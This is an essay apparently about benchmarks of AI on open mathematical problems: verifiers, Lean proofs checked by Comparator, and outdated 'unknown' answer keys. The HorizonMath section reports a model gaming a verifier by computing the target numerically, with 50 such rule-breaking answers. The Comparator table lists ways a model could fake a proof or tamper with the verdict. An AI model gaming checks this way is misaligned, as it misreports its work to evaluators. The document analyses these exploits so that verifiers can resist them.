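The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath: Open Problems from questions whose answers are specific mathematical objects, such as polynomials, graphs or algorithms. Each problem has its own verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution without needing a known solution. The collection grew from 14 problems in the pilot version to 50 by the end of July 2026.

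One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Here is one of order 4:

```
1   1   1   1
1  −1   1  −1
1   1  −1  −1
1  −1  −1   1
```

The second and third rows, for example, agree in the first and fourth positions and differ in the other two. In matrix notation the condition is HHᵀ = nI, so multiplying the matrix by its transpose gives n along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. The order must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. Mathematicians have long conjectured that every multiple of 4 works, but until August 2026 nobody had found a matrix of order 668.

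There are 2^446,224 ways to fill a grid of that size, a number with more than 134,000 digits, so trying them all is hopeless. Checking one grid means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which a laptop can do in seconds.

In August, Alpöge posted on X a Hadamard matrix of order 668 that he had found with two other people and Claude. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) describes checking it on a phone with about 20 lines of Python. On 12 August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. Nechita's one serious complaint is that the matrix reveals almost nothing about how it was found. The verifier checks only the matrix, so a solver can pass without explaining the method.

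Other problems in the collection ask for a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can test directly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the post that introduced the pilot, explains that the model instead submits an algorithm, which the verifier runs on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for trial and error. An algorithm that succeeds on all of them probably works in general, but it could still fail on an untested number.

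Epoch AI first gave the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Both could generally solve easier variants with known solutions. On the real problems, they sometimes recognised that the question was open and gave up, a response that The Impossible Test would have given full marks.

Epoch AI retires a problem once somebody solves it, because later models could look up the solution. It therefore sorts problems by significance and reports which levels AI has reached, rather than giving models percentage scores. The levels range from "moderately interesting" (posed at least ten years ago and tried by at least two independent teams) to "breakthrough".

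### Twenty matching digits

HorizonMath, another collection of this kind, does give percentage scores. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes its 113 problems, ten of which have known solutions and are included for calibration. Most of the problems require a closed form, meaning an exact formula for a number that people can so far only approximate. Others require an object like the Hadamard matrix, or an improvement of any size on a published record.

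In one of these, the prompt gave a complicated integral from a physics calculation, with a value of about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The verifier calculates the integral and the formula separately and compares their digits. A formula passes if it matches to 20 digits, or to as many as the researchers could confirm if that is fewer. This one matched to 140, and Wang and colleagues also give a derivation.

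Without a derivation, matching digits are only evidence that a formula is correct. The number e^(π√163) isn't a whole number, but it differs from 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth. A check to 12 decimal places could miss the difference, though a check to 20 would find it. Wang and colleagues therefore call a formula a strong conjecture if it passes the numerical check but hasn't been proved.

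The model may also skip the mathematics, which is a bigger danger than a coincidental match. It can calculate the integral numerically and return the digits, which match because they come from the same calculation. HorizonMath forbids this and uses a second language model to check each answer for forbidden methods. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gave 50 answers that passed the numerical test but broke the rules, and 10 that passed both checks. Without the second check, it would have scored about 53% instead of 9%.

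HorizonMath's scores therefore depend partly on a validator, a language model that screens answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may accept an answer that exploits a subtle loophole or reject an unusual but legitimate formula.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with 11.5% at its highest effort setting. It solved 13 problems, of which 7 were calibration problems and 6 were among the 103 that people had not solved. GPT-5.4 Pro had also solved three of those six. Experts in the relevant fields checked all six solutions.

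### When nothing can pass

A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. For example, one HorizonMath problem asks for three Latin squares of order 10 that are all orthogonal to one another. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each digit appears once in every row and column, and two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every ordered pair of digits exactly once. Nobody knows whether three squares like this exist. If they don't, no response can pass, and even a model that proved they don't exist would score 0.

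Because of problems like this, Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the Open Problems, or 5 to 20 out of 50, are unsolvable. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the estimate adds up very rough guesses about each problem. Epoch AI left out problems that mathematicians generally believe have no solution, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, but kept some on which opinion is divided. If mathematicians accept a proof that an object doesn't exist, Epoch AI will update the problem's status by hand, so a model could eventually get credit for the proof, though not from the verifier.

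An object can also exist but be too large to check. Epoch AI removed a problem about quantities called stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample exists.

On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers would have missed correct solutions. One was to find a surface with an unusually large number of singularities, which are points where a surface isn't smooth. The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that passing the string through itself once is enough to untie it. A month earlier, Epoch AI had changed the prompt for the surface problem because the verifier couldn't handle one of the methods the original prompt allowed.

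A model that solved either problem might have been marked wrong, just as it would be under a key that listed the answer as "unknown". So checking solutions doesn't remove the discovery penalty, although an evaluator can at least find and fix a faulty verifier. Epoch AI tests its verifiers on problem variants with known solutions, but such tests are less useful for kinds of solutions nobody has thought of.

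On the same day it also removed a problem about hypergraphs, this time because it decided the problem wasn't notable enough. This was the first problem in the collection that AI had solved. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* traces the problem to a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and there is no object to inspect. Adamczewski and Bloom make this their main criticism of both collections. In FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, they ask for proofs in Lean instead. Legendre's conjecture isn't one of its problems, but it is short enough to show the format:

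```
theorem legendre : ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
    ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n^2 < p ∧ p < (n+1)^2 := sorry
```

The condition 0 < n restricts the statement to positive whole numbers. "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A model has to replace it with a proof of the statement or prove the statement's negation.

A false conjecture is as good a test question as a true one, because models are allowed to either prove or disprove it. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether the conjecture is true.

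Questions that ask for a value need to be restated as claims that can be proved or disproved. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom turned this into three conjectures, one for each value, for a model to prove or disprove.

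The benchmark has 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Paul Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still open there. He wanted the most interesting and difficult ones, and required that a solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He describes the choice as very personal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

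### What the checker compares

A model under pressure to submit something may find a way to make a false proof look valid. Comparator, a program maintained by the organisation that develops Lean, guards against this. It compares the model's submission with the evaluators' own copy of the conjecture, and runs the proof through Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each logical step.

| What an invalid submission might do | Why it fails |
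|---|---|
| Prove an easier theorem that resembles the conjecture | The statement must be identical to the evaluators' copy |
| Change a definition, for example so that every number counts as prime | Every definition that the statement relies on must be identical too |
| Assume the conjecture as an axiom, or leave a gap in the proof | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Get a false step past Lean's usual checks | Comparator checks the whole proof again from the beginning |
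| Alter Lean or its library on the model's own machine | Only the text of the proof leaves that machine |
| Include code that interferes with the verdict while the proof compiles | Compilation happens in a sandbox, and Comparator reaches its verdict outside it |

The evaluators still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI concedes that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare and fairly easy to spot. It had earlier avoided Lean when designing Open Problems, partly because models might exploit such bugs.

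### Two out of sixty-eight

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra scored 3% at launch by settling 2 of the 68 conjectures, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0%. By 29 October, Epoch AI had counted 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI.

Astra settled a third conjecture in the same run, but the researchers left it out of the score because the solution had cost $405 at the model's real prices. OpenAI had not yet published those prices at the time of the run, so the researchers had measured spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Their correction isn't perfect, because the model had paced its work by a larger budget than intended.

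They also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, it settled five conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

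All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The model made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and settled none. A single $300 attempt evidently misses some conjectures the model can settle, but for most of the list, trying again made no difference.

Problem 1 shows the value of accepting disproofs as well as proofs. Erdős posed it in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction got the largest member down to about 0.22 × 2^n. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough, so the conjecture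 is false.

A verifier for objects could have checked any one of these sets, but not the claim that the fraction has no lower limit. Erdős and his colleagues had expected the opposite of what Astra proved on problem 74, too. A grader using an answer key based on the experts' expectations would have marked both disproofs wrong.

### The same models on easier conjectures

A score on open problems depends heavily on who chose the problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used the same prove-or-disprove format for 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Google's Gemini selected them from a larger set, with instructions to leave out famous open problems, and a Gemini-based agent translated them into Lean.

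With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of the conjectures, GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random sample of 100, with a limit of $200. It scored 0% on FrontierMath Erdős with a larger budget.

Many of the sequence conjectures may be open because hardly anyone has tried to resolve them. Most have probably received little attention: one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. That makes OEIS Open a poor measure of whether AI can make important discoveries. It is more useful for comparing models than a harder test would be, since a test on which four out of five models score 0 can't rank those four.

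Adamczewski also found that success rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, so a success rate from a test like this means little unless the budget is reported with it. Neither access to the mathematical literature nor a set-up that let the model delegate work to copies of itself made a difference.

### What a formal check leaves out

Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. If the writer of the Legendre statement had left out the condition 0 < n, the statement would also cover n = 0, where it is false because there is no prime between 0 and 1. A model could disprove it in a line or two, and Comparator would correctly accept the disproof, even though it wouldn't settle Legendre's conjecture. SiliconANGLE (2026) similarly reported that, for ten results OpenAI announced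 in August with Lean certificates, a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem.

Such mistakes do occur. Adamczewski first used an older checker called SafeVerify, which accepted 147 of Claude Opus 4.8's solutions. When he ran the solutions through Comparator, it rejected those to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources, so the total became 144.

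Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Erdős problem 741 asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, which mathematicians define in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an earlier AI system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

Faulty statements are probably easier to settle than faithful ones, so they make up a larger share of the solved problems than of the whole test. If a test has 100 statements, 2 of them faulty and trivial to settle, a model that settles both and 3 of the others scores 5%, but two of its five successes are worthless. The top score on FrontierMath Erdős was two conjectures, so a single faulty statement could have changed the result considerably. Contributors to a public library had formalised 50 of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI used AI to formalise the other 18, and Bloom reviewed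 them. At launch, Epoch AI was seeking further expert review because errors might remain.

A correct argument can also be too expensive to put into Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI reports that the proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the paper could cite but that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A model that found such a proof with a $300 budget would very likely run out of money before finishing the formal version and would score 0, whereas First Proof's referees would have read the 18-page version.

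Partial results earn nothing. Chamberland and Straub's weaker version of Legendre's conjecture wouldn't count as progress on the original. Neither would a proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, although mathematicians often treat such a proof as settling the matter for now. Accepting disproofs handles false conjectures, but no submission can pass if neither the statement nor its negation follows from Lean's axioms, as with the continuum hypothesis.

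Outside mathematics, mechanical checks work mainly for tasks that a computer can carry out and measure. Wang and colleagues mention FrontierCS, a set of more than 100 open-ended computing problems. None has a known best solution, and a program scores each attempt from 0 to 100. But a molecule that might cure a disease needs laboratory tests and then trials in patients. An explanation of why the Bronze Age kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed can't be run or compiled, so somebody has to read it and weigh the evidence.

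## How fast answer keys go out of date, and the case for revising them

Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean, so an evaluator who asks about medicine, history or current affairs still needs an answer key. People who favour revising keys accept that some answers will go out of date and want somebody to correct them regularly. The faster answers go out of date, the more work this takes. The Riemann entry is only one case. There is better evidence for ordinary factual questions, and a count of solved Erdős conjectures gives a first idea of the rate for open questions.

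### Factual questions whose answers change

SelfAware's answer key lists China as the world's most populous country. India has since overtaken it, so a model that answers "India" is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures how common such outdated answers are in five popular sets of factual questions.

They first had a small language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. A program then searched the web for the current answer to each one, trying Wikipedia first and Google if that wasn't enough. All the searches took place on 18 and 19 July 2025. The researchers also put the questions to eight language models, which gave them three answers to compare: the key's answer y, the web answer y* and a model's answer ŷ. They defined two rates:

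- The Dataset Drift Score is the share of time-sensitive questions for which y ≠ y*.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share of time-sensitive questions for which ŷ = y* but ŷ ≠ y, so that an up-to-date model loses the mark.

Both are shares of the time-sensitive questions only. Multiplying the drift score by the proportion of time-sensitive questions gives the share of the whole test, which is in the last column here:

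| Question set | Released | Questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

Drift scores of 24 to 64% sound alarming, but they come to between 0.8 and 8.8% of all the questions.

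The figures at both ends of that range are also doubtful. According to the same paper, GPT-4o-mini matched the web answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. A drift score of 63.8% means the answer key matched the web answer on only 36.2%. The model must therefore have matched the web answer when the key did not on at least 41.6% of the questions. The Evaluation Misleading Rate is defined as that share, but the paper reports it as 17.1%. The language model that compared the answers was right 97% of the time in a human check, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap. The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions also equal, to two decimal places, Qwen2.5-14B's rates of matching the web answer on those two sets. Somebody may have copied figures into the wrong row. The other three drift scores, from 28 to 37%, don't have this problem and are a safer guide.

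Even those shares are probably too high, because some of the web answers are wrong. Three experts checked 105 of them and found 89.5% correct. A wrong web answer will usually differ from a correct key, which makes the key look outdated. If 10.5% of the web answers are wrong and none of those match the key, then m = 0.105 + 0.895d, where m is the measured share of outdated keys and d is the true share. This correction lowers SelfAware's share from 28% to 20%, and the shares for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA from 37% to just under 30%.

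Other errors are harder to correct for. The search program's instructions allowed evidence that was "not the most recent", so some web answers may be as old as the answer key. Jiang and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers in each set were right when it came out, so an entry that was wrong from the start counts as drift.

A question set's age doesn't predict its score very well. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA have almost the same score, though TriviaQA is five years older. SelfAware is the newest, but many of its questions come from older sets.

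The Evaluation Misleading Rate ranged from 7.6 to 24.1%. GPT-4o-mini matched the most web answers on all five sets and had the highest misleading rate on four of them. On TruthfulQA its rate was 23.1%, compared with 8.1% for Llama 3 8B. These rates correspond to 4.5% and 1.6% of the whole test, so the old key lowered the score of GPT-4o-mini, the better-informed model, by about three points more.

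### How long conjectures stay open

These results don't cover entries that read "unknown", because a question counts as time-sensitive only if it has a checkable answer. Adamczewski and Bloom list 17 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős as solved between August and 29 October 2026. If a key had given "unknown" for all 68, a quarter of its entries would have gone out of date in under three months. The true number may be higher, since people update the list by hand and may have missed some solutions.

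A constant rate of solution would imply a half-life, the time in which half the remaining conjectures get solved. If 51 of 68 are still open after t days, the half-life is

h = t × ln 2 / ln(68/51) ≈ 2.4t.

The start date is known only to be in August, so t is 59 to 89 days and h is 142 to 214 days, or roughly five to seven months. After a year, 17 to 31% of the conjectures would still be open.

A constant rate is a poor model, though. In October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs at once, which settled many of the 17 conjectures. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of the 17 came from that release and the other 5 arrived evenly over 75 days. The half-life would be about six months with the release included and almost two years without it. Anyone calculating the rate has to guess how often such releases will happen, and one release is hardly enough evidence for that.

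The rate also changes as models improve. Before this benchmark, Thomas Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of similar quality. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collected 110 mathematical problems that people or AI systems solved in 2026. Of the solutions, 34 date from January to June and 76 from July to September, an increase from about 6 a month to about 25. The search targeted recent solutions, so the sample isn't random, but the increase is large enough to take into account.

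However, the easiest conjectures on a list tend to be settled first, so the ones that remain should stay open longer. Epoch AI repeatedly failed to settle most of the list, which suggests that many of the conjectures are much harder than the few its models settled.

### Which "unknown" entries have expired

No one seems to have published an audit of KUQ, Known Unknowns or The Impossible Test against the results of 2026. In The Impossible Test, the obvious candidates for outdated answers are famous problems. Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics, one of its sources, has long included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, but Noever and McKee may not have made a question from every problem on the list. If they included the Riemann hypothesis, its entry in the answer key has been wrong since 21 November.

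The items printed in full show how hard an audit would be. The status of Legendre's conjecture is easy to check, and nobody has built a muon collider, but another item is "Develop quantum memory for secure data storage". Physicists have built quantum memories in laboratories, and the item doesn't specify how long one must last or how secure it must be, so an auditor could defend calling it either still unsolved or solved before the test existed.

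It can be unclear when a KUQ question becomes answerable. One published example is "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?", which has no answer until 2033 if the ten years began when the dataset first appeared, but never expires if they begin whenever someone reads it. An auditor also couldn't rely entirely on the class labels, because some question types were missing and Kirichenko and colleagues had to reconstruct them with a program that compares the meanings of texts.

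The Navier–Stokes problem shows why an auditor needs the exact wording. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem is, roughly, whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. The institute will accept a proof of any one of four statements. Two are that smooth solutions always exist, either in unbounded space or in a space that repeats periodically. The other two are that solutions can break down in those settings, with an outside force allowed to act on the fluid. A proof of breakdown with such a force could win the prize without settling whether solutions can break down when there is no force. A maintainer who reads that somebody has "solved Navier–Stokes" needs to find out which statement they proved before changing an entry.

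Yao and colleagues audited the labels in an early, 90-problem version of their benchmark, which mixes solved and open problems. Four problems labeled "open" turned out to have solutions from 2026, including the question of whether ζ(5), the sum 1 + 1/2^5 + 1/3^5 + …, is irrational. Another 26 stayed in the open group. If no others left it, 4 of 30 "open" labels (13%) had expired.

The same review found mistakes among the "solved" labels. Yao and colleagues removed one problem because its answer was already in the literature, so it had never been open by their definition. They removed another because somebody had refuted the claimed solution. A maintainer who changes "unknown" to "yes" as soon as a solution is announced will therefore sometimes have to change it back.

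### When one result changes many answers

A single result can also affect entries that don't mention it, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition involves at most three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables there are 2^n choices to try. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed δ > 0, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, which means that clever methods can reduce the exponent only by a constant factor.

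On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis produced by its AI. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that it came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The refutation also disproves a "strong" version of the hypothesis, the claim that no method does much better than trying every choice when each condition may involve many variables.

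Computer scientists had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard. Here is what happens to four possible entries in a key, where "subexponential" means fewer than 2^(δn) steps for every δ > 0 once n is large:

| Question | Entry before October 2026 | Entry now |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Exponential Time Hypothesis true? | Unknown | No |
| Can a subexponential algorithm solve the three-colour problem? | No, if the hypothesis is true | Yes |
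| Can an algorithm find the edit distance between two texts in about n^1.9 steps? | No, if the strong version is true | Unknown |
| Is P equal to NP? | Unknown | Unknown |

The three-colour problem is to decide whether n points can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. It translates into a 3-SAT formula with 3n variables, one for each pairing of a point with a colour. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT therefore also gives one for three-colouring, which changes the old answer from "no" to "yes".

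The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The standard method takes about n² steps for texts of n letters. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved in 2015 that a much faster method, such as one taking n^1.9 steps, would refute the strong hypothesis. This was a good reason to doubt that such a method exists, but the strong hypothesis has since been refuted. The refutation doesn't provide a faster method, so the answer to whether one exists may still be "no", and other unproved assumptions may support that answer. But a key that relied on the strong hypothesis should go back to "unknown".

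P versus NP stays open because a subexponential algorithm can still take more than polynomial time. For example, 2^√n eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

Revising a key can mean removing an answer as well as adding one, as the edit-distance entry shows. A maintainer who had entered "no, if the strong hypothesis is true" could find the entry by searching for the hypothesis, but one who had shortened it to "no" would have to remember that the answer depended on it. Keys should therefore record the assumptions behind each answer. This record would also help when a result confirms an assumption, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did for Chamberland and Straub's theorem about primes.

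### Keys with dates and versions

People who favour revision want each entry to have a date, a source and a time for its next review. When an answer changes, the maintainers would publish a new version of the key and keep the old one, and evaluators would report which version they used. Readers could use the date to interpret an "unknown" entry, and a model that is right when the key is outdated would lose marks only until the next version comes out.

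FreshQA, the set of current-affairs questions that AbstentionBench used to find recently changed answers, sorts its questions into never-changing, slow-changing and fast-changing. It links most of them to evidence and sets a review time for those that can change. In a version from about September 2025, the answer to the question about the first female president of the United States is that there has never been one. That answer is next due for review on 7 November 2028, the day of the next presidential election. A question about when the film *Metropolis* enters the public domain in Germany is next due for review on 1 January 2047.

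This works well for events with known dates, but open questions get a vaguer schedule. For the question of why all quickly verifiable problems are also quickly solvable, the accepted answer is that this is the P versus NP problem, which remains open, and the review time is "occasionally". It's hard to see what else the maintainers could have written in 2025, but two reviews a year would have caught the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis months late.

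Some answers in the never-changing category can change too. The maintainers put "When did cannabis become legal in the United States?" there, with no review time, although Congress could change the answer. Another question is about the month of 2021 in which Alphabet's market value reached its all-time high. The premise that the record was set in 2021 will always be false, but the accepted answer also dates the record to September 2025, and any later record makes that date wrong.

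OpenFrontiers applies the idea to open research problems. Alongside their benchmark, Yao and colleagues compiled a corpus of 12,151 problem records from 62 collections, 93% of them in mathematics. Each record has a status and the date to which that status applies. In the version of 10 October 2026, the statuses are:

| Status | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 6,162 | 50.7% |
| Unassessed | 5,591 | 46.0% |
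| Partially solved | 354 | 2.9% |
| Solved | 41 | 0.3% |
| Disputed or withdrawn | 3 | under 0.1% |

"Unassessed" means that the original source contains no claim about whether the problem is still open. More than 60% of these records come from one set of workshop problem lists, which may not have been updated after the workshop. Marking them "unassessed" instead of "open" prevents an evaluator from treating an old list as evidence that nobody knows the answer today.

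Even "open" means only that a source described the problem as open. Yao and colleagues didn't check each one, and they warn against treating the label as verification. An evaluator who wants to count "nobody knows" as correct would have to exclude the unassessed records and then check the ones labeled "open". By this standard, most "unknown" entries in older tests are also unassessed.

Each solved problem in the benchmark also has a grade for its evidence. Of the 110 solutions, 85 were checked by compiling a complete Lean proof or recomputing an explicit object such as a counterexample. Another 21 were supported by a publication, the source list or an independent proof, and 4 still awaited verification. A maintainer could use these grades to decide when to change a key. The 4 unverified problems could be left out of the scoring until somebody checks their solutions, so that no answer is marked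 against a claim that may prove false.

### What revision costs

The main objection to revising a key is that scores from different versions are hard to compare. If an evaluator changes five entries in a 100-question test, a model's score can move by up to five points even if the model has not changed. A model that scores 72% on the new key may not be better than a rival that scored 70% on the old one.

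Defenders can answer that evaluators should store the models' responses, as forecasters do, and score them against both versions of the answer key. If an entry was always wrong, such as 48 chromosomes, every model should get a new mark. If the world has changed, each response should keep the mark from the version in force when the model gave it. A later census doesn't make "China" a mistake in a response given when it was correct. Open questions fit neither case neatly, as with the August answers to the Riemann question. An evaluator with both versions on file can report both marks and say which one is the headline score.

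Adamczewski and Bloom suggest another remedy, which is to drop conjectures solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This makes the comparison fair but shrinks the test. For a model that solves half of the conjectures, the standard error is 6 percentage points with 68 conjectures and 7 with 51. At the constant rate calculated earlier, only 12 to 21 conjectures would remain after a year, and the standard error would be 11 to 14 points. The remaining conjectures would also tend to be harder, so a better model could score lower on them than its predecessor did on the full list.

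Upkeep also takes labour, and automation is not yet accurate enough to replace people. SelfAware has 276 time-sensitive questions, and the web answers contradicted the key on 78 of them. At the error rate found in the human check, about 29 of the 276 web answers would be wrong. If all 29 are among the contradictions, replacing the key with the web answers would correct 49 entries and put wrong answers into up to 29 others. Jiang and colleagues say their search program isn't meant to replace routine updating, but people could use it to choose which entries to check, since checking 78 contradictions by hand is a much smaller job than checking 2,475 questions.

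Correcting the answer key may not be enough, because some questions come with outdated material. Each BoolQ question has a supporting passage, and Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the key more often than with the web answers, by 12.2 percentage points, when it was given the passages, but slightly less often, by 2.7 points, when it wasn't. The passages apparently led the model to answer from the old facts. If a maintainer corrected only the key, a model that relied on the passage, as the test expects, would start losing marks.

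The main work in updating an answer key for open questions is finding and confirming solutions. Yao and colleagues' searches produced 291 leads to solved problems, of which they verified 257. AI agents reviewed the benchmark's formal statements. That should reduce the work of upkeep, though maintainers who rely on AI reviewers also have to check for the reviewers' mistakes.

### How often to review a key

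If entries expire at a constant rate with a half-life of h days, a maintainer who wants at most a share s of them outdated should review the key every h × log₂(1/(1 − s)) days. For s = 5%, that is about 0.074h days. This interval is only 11 to 16 days using the Erdős figures and about four to six months for SelfAware's time-sensitive questions. The true interval for SelfAware is probably longer, because many of the questions are older than the set.

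These intervals are rough, and the Erdős one has all the faults of the constant rate used to calculate it. If solutions arrive in large batches, a maintainer would do better to check the key after each big release than every fortnight. A less frequent regular review could then catch the results that attract less attention.

To choose between these schedules, researchers need a random sample of entries, with the date each one was written, the dates of later checks and the date of any resolution. They also need to know whether each resolution came alone or in a batch. None of the existing data meet these requirements. Bloom chose the Erdős conjectures for their interest and difficulty, Yao and colleagues found their solved problems by looking for solutions, and Jiang and colleagues compared each key with the web only once.

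The OpenFrontiers corpus could supply part of what is missing. If its maintainers publish another version in a year, anyone can count how many of the 6,162 open records have changed status, although the labels will lag behind events whenever the sources do. KUQ would complement it because KUQ isn't limited to mathematics. Its 437 questions about unsolved problems are few enough for a small team to check by hand. If 5% of them now have answers, the team would find about 22 resolutions, a few more than the Erdős list has, from a much wider range of subjects.

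## What an outdated "unknown" costs a model that is right

Until somebody reviews the answer key, a model can lose marks for correctly answering a question that the key still lists as "unknown". This loss, the discovery penalty, is easiest to see on a test where every item is keyed "unknown". Suppose such a test has 100 questions and 17 of them now have answers, the same number of solved conjectures that Epoch AI had counted on its Erdős list by late October. Under the corrected key, a model earns a mark for each correct answer to those 17 and for each abstention on the other 83.

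| Model | Outdated key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on all 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Solves the 17, abstains on the rest | 83 | 100 |
| Invents answers to the same 17, abstains on the rest | 83 | 83 |
| Invents answers to 17 open questions, abstains on the rest | 83 | 66 |

Under the outdated key, the solver finishes 17 marks behind a model that never tried and level with two that made things up.

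At least one real test has this design, though its questions have known answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes giving models 100 questions derived from TruthfulQA, with no supporting text. A response counted as correct only if it began with "ABSTAIN". A program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would therefore score 100%, while a model that answered correctly from memory would be counted as hallucinating. The paper presents the score as a measure of whether models abstain when told to, which is fair, but it would be misleading as a measure of truthfulness.

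### When the better model ranks lower

Let n be the number of items keyed "unknown", and k the number that now have answers. A model answers s of them correctly, invents answers to f others and abstains on the rest. Its score under the outdated key is

n − s − f.

Under the outdated key, each correct answer or invention lowers the score by one mark. The model loses s marks, or s/n of the total, for its correct answers. Under the corrected key, it would score n − k + s − g, where g counts only the inventions on questions that are still open.

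One model, Ada, solves 12 of the questions and invents answers to 2 open ones. Another, Bob, solves none and invents answers to 10 open ones. Ada beats Bob 93 to 73 under the corrected key but loses 86 to 90 under the outdated one. In general, if one model solves *a* more questions than another and invents *b* fewer answers, the outdated key ranks it lower whenever *a* is greater than *b*.

As developers train models to invent less, b shrinks towards zero, so even a small lead in solved questions is enough to reverse the order. An outdated answer key does the least harm when models fabricate a lot, because the differences in fabrication outweigh everything else.

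Most tests also contain ordinary questions with correct answer keys. If the better model leads by L marks on those, the ranking reverses only when a is greater than b + L.

### The same key as a training reward

Developers also use answer keys for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question, a program gives the response a reward, and training makes higher-reward responses more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and compares each reward with the average across those attempts.

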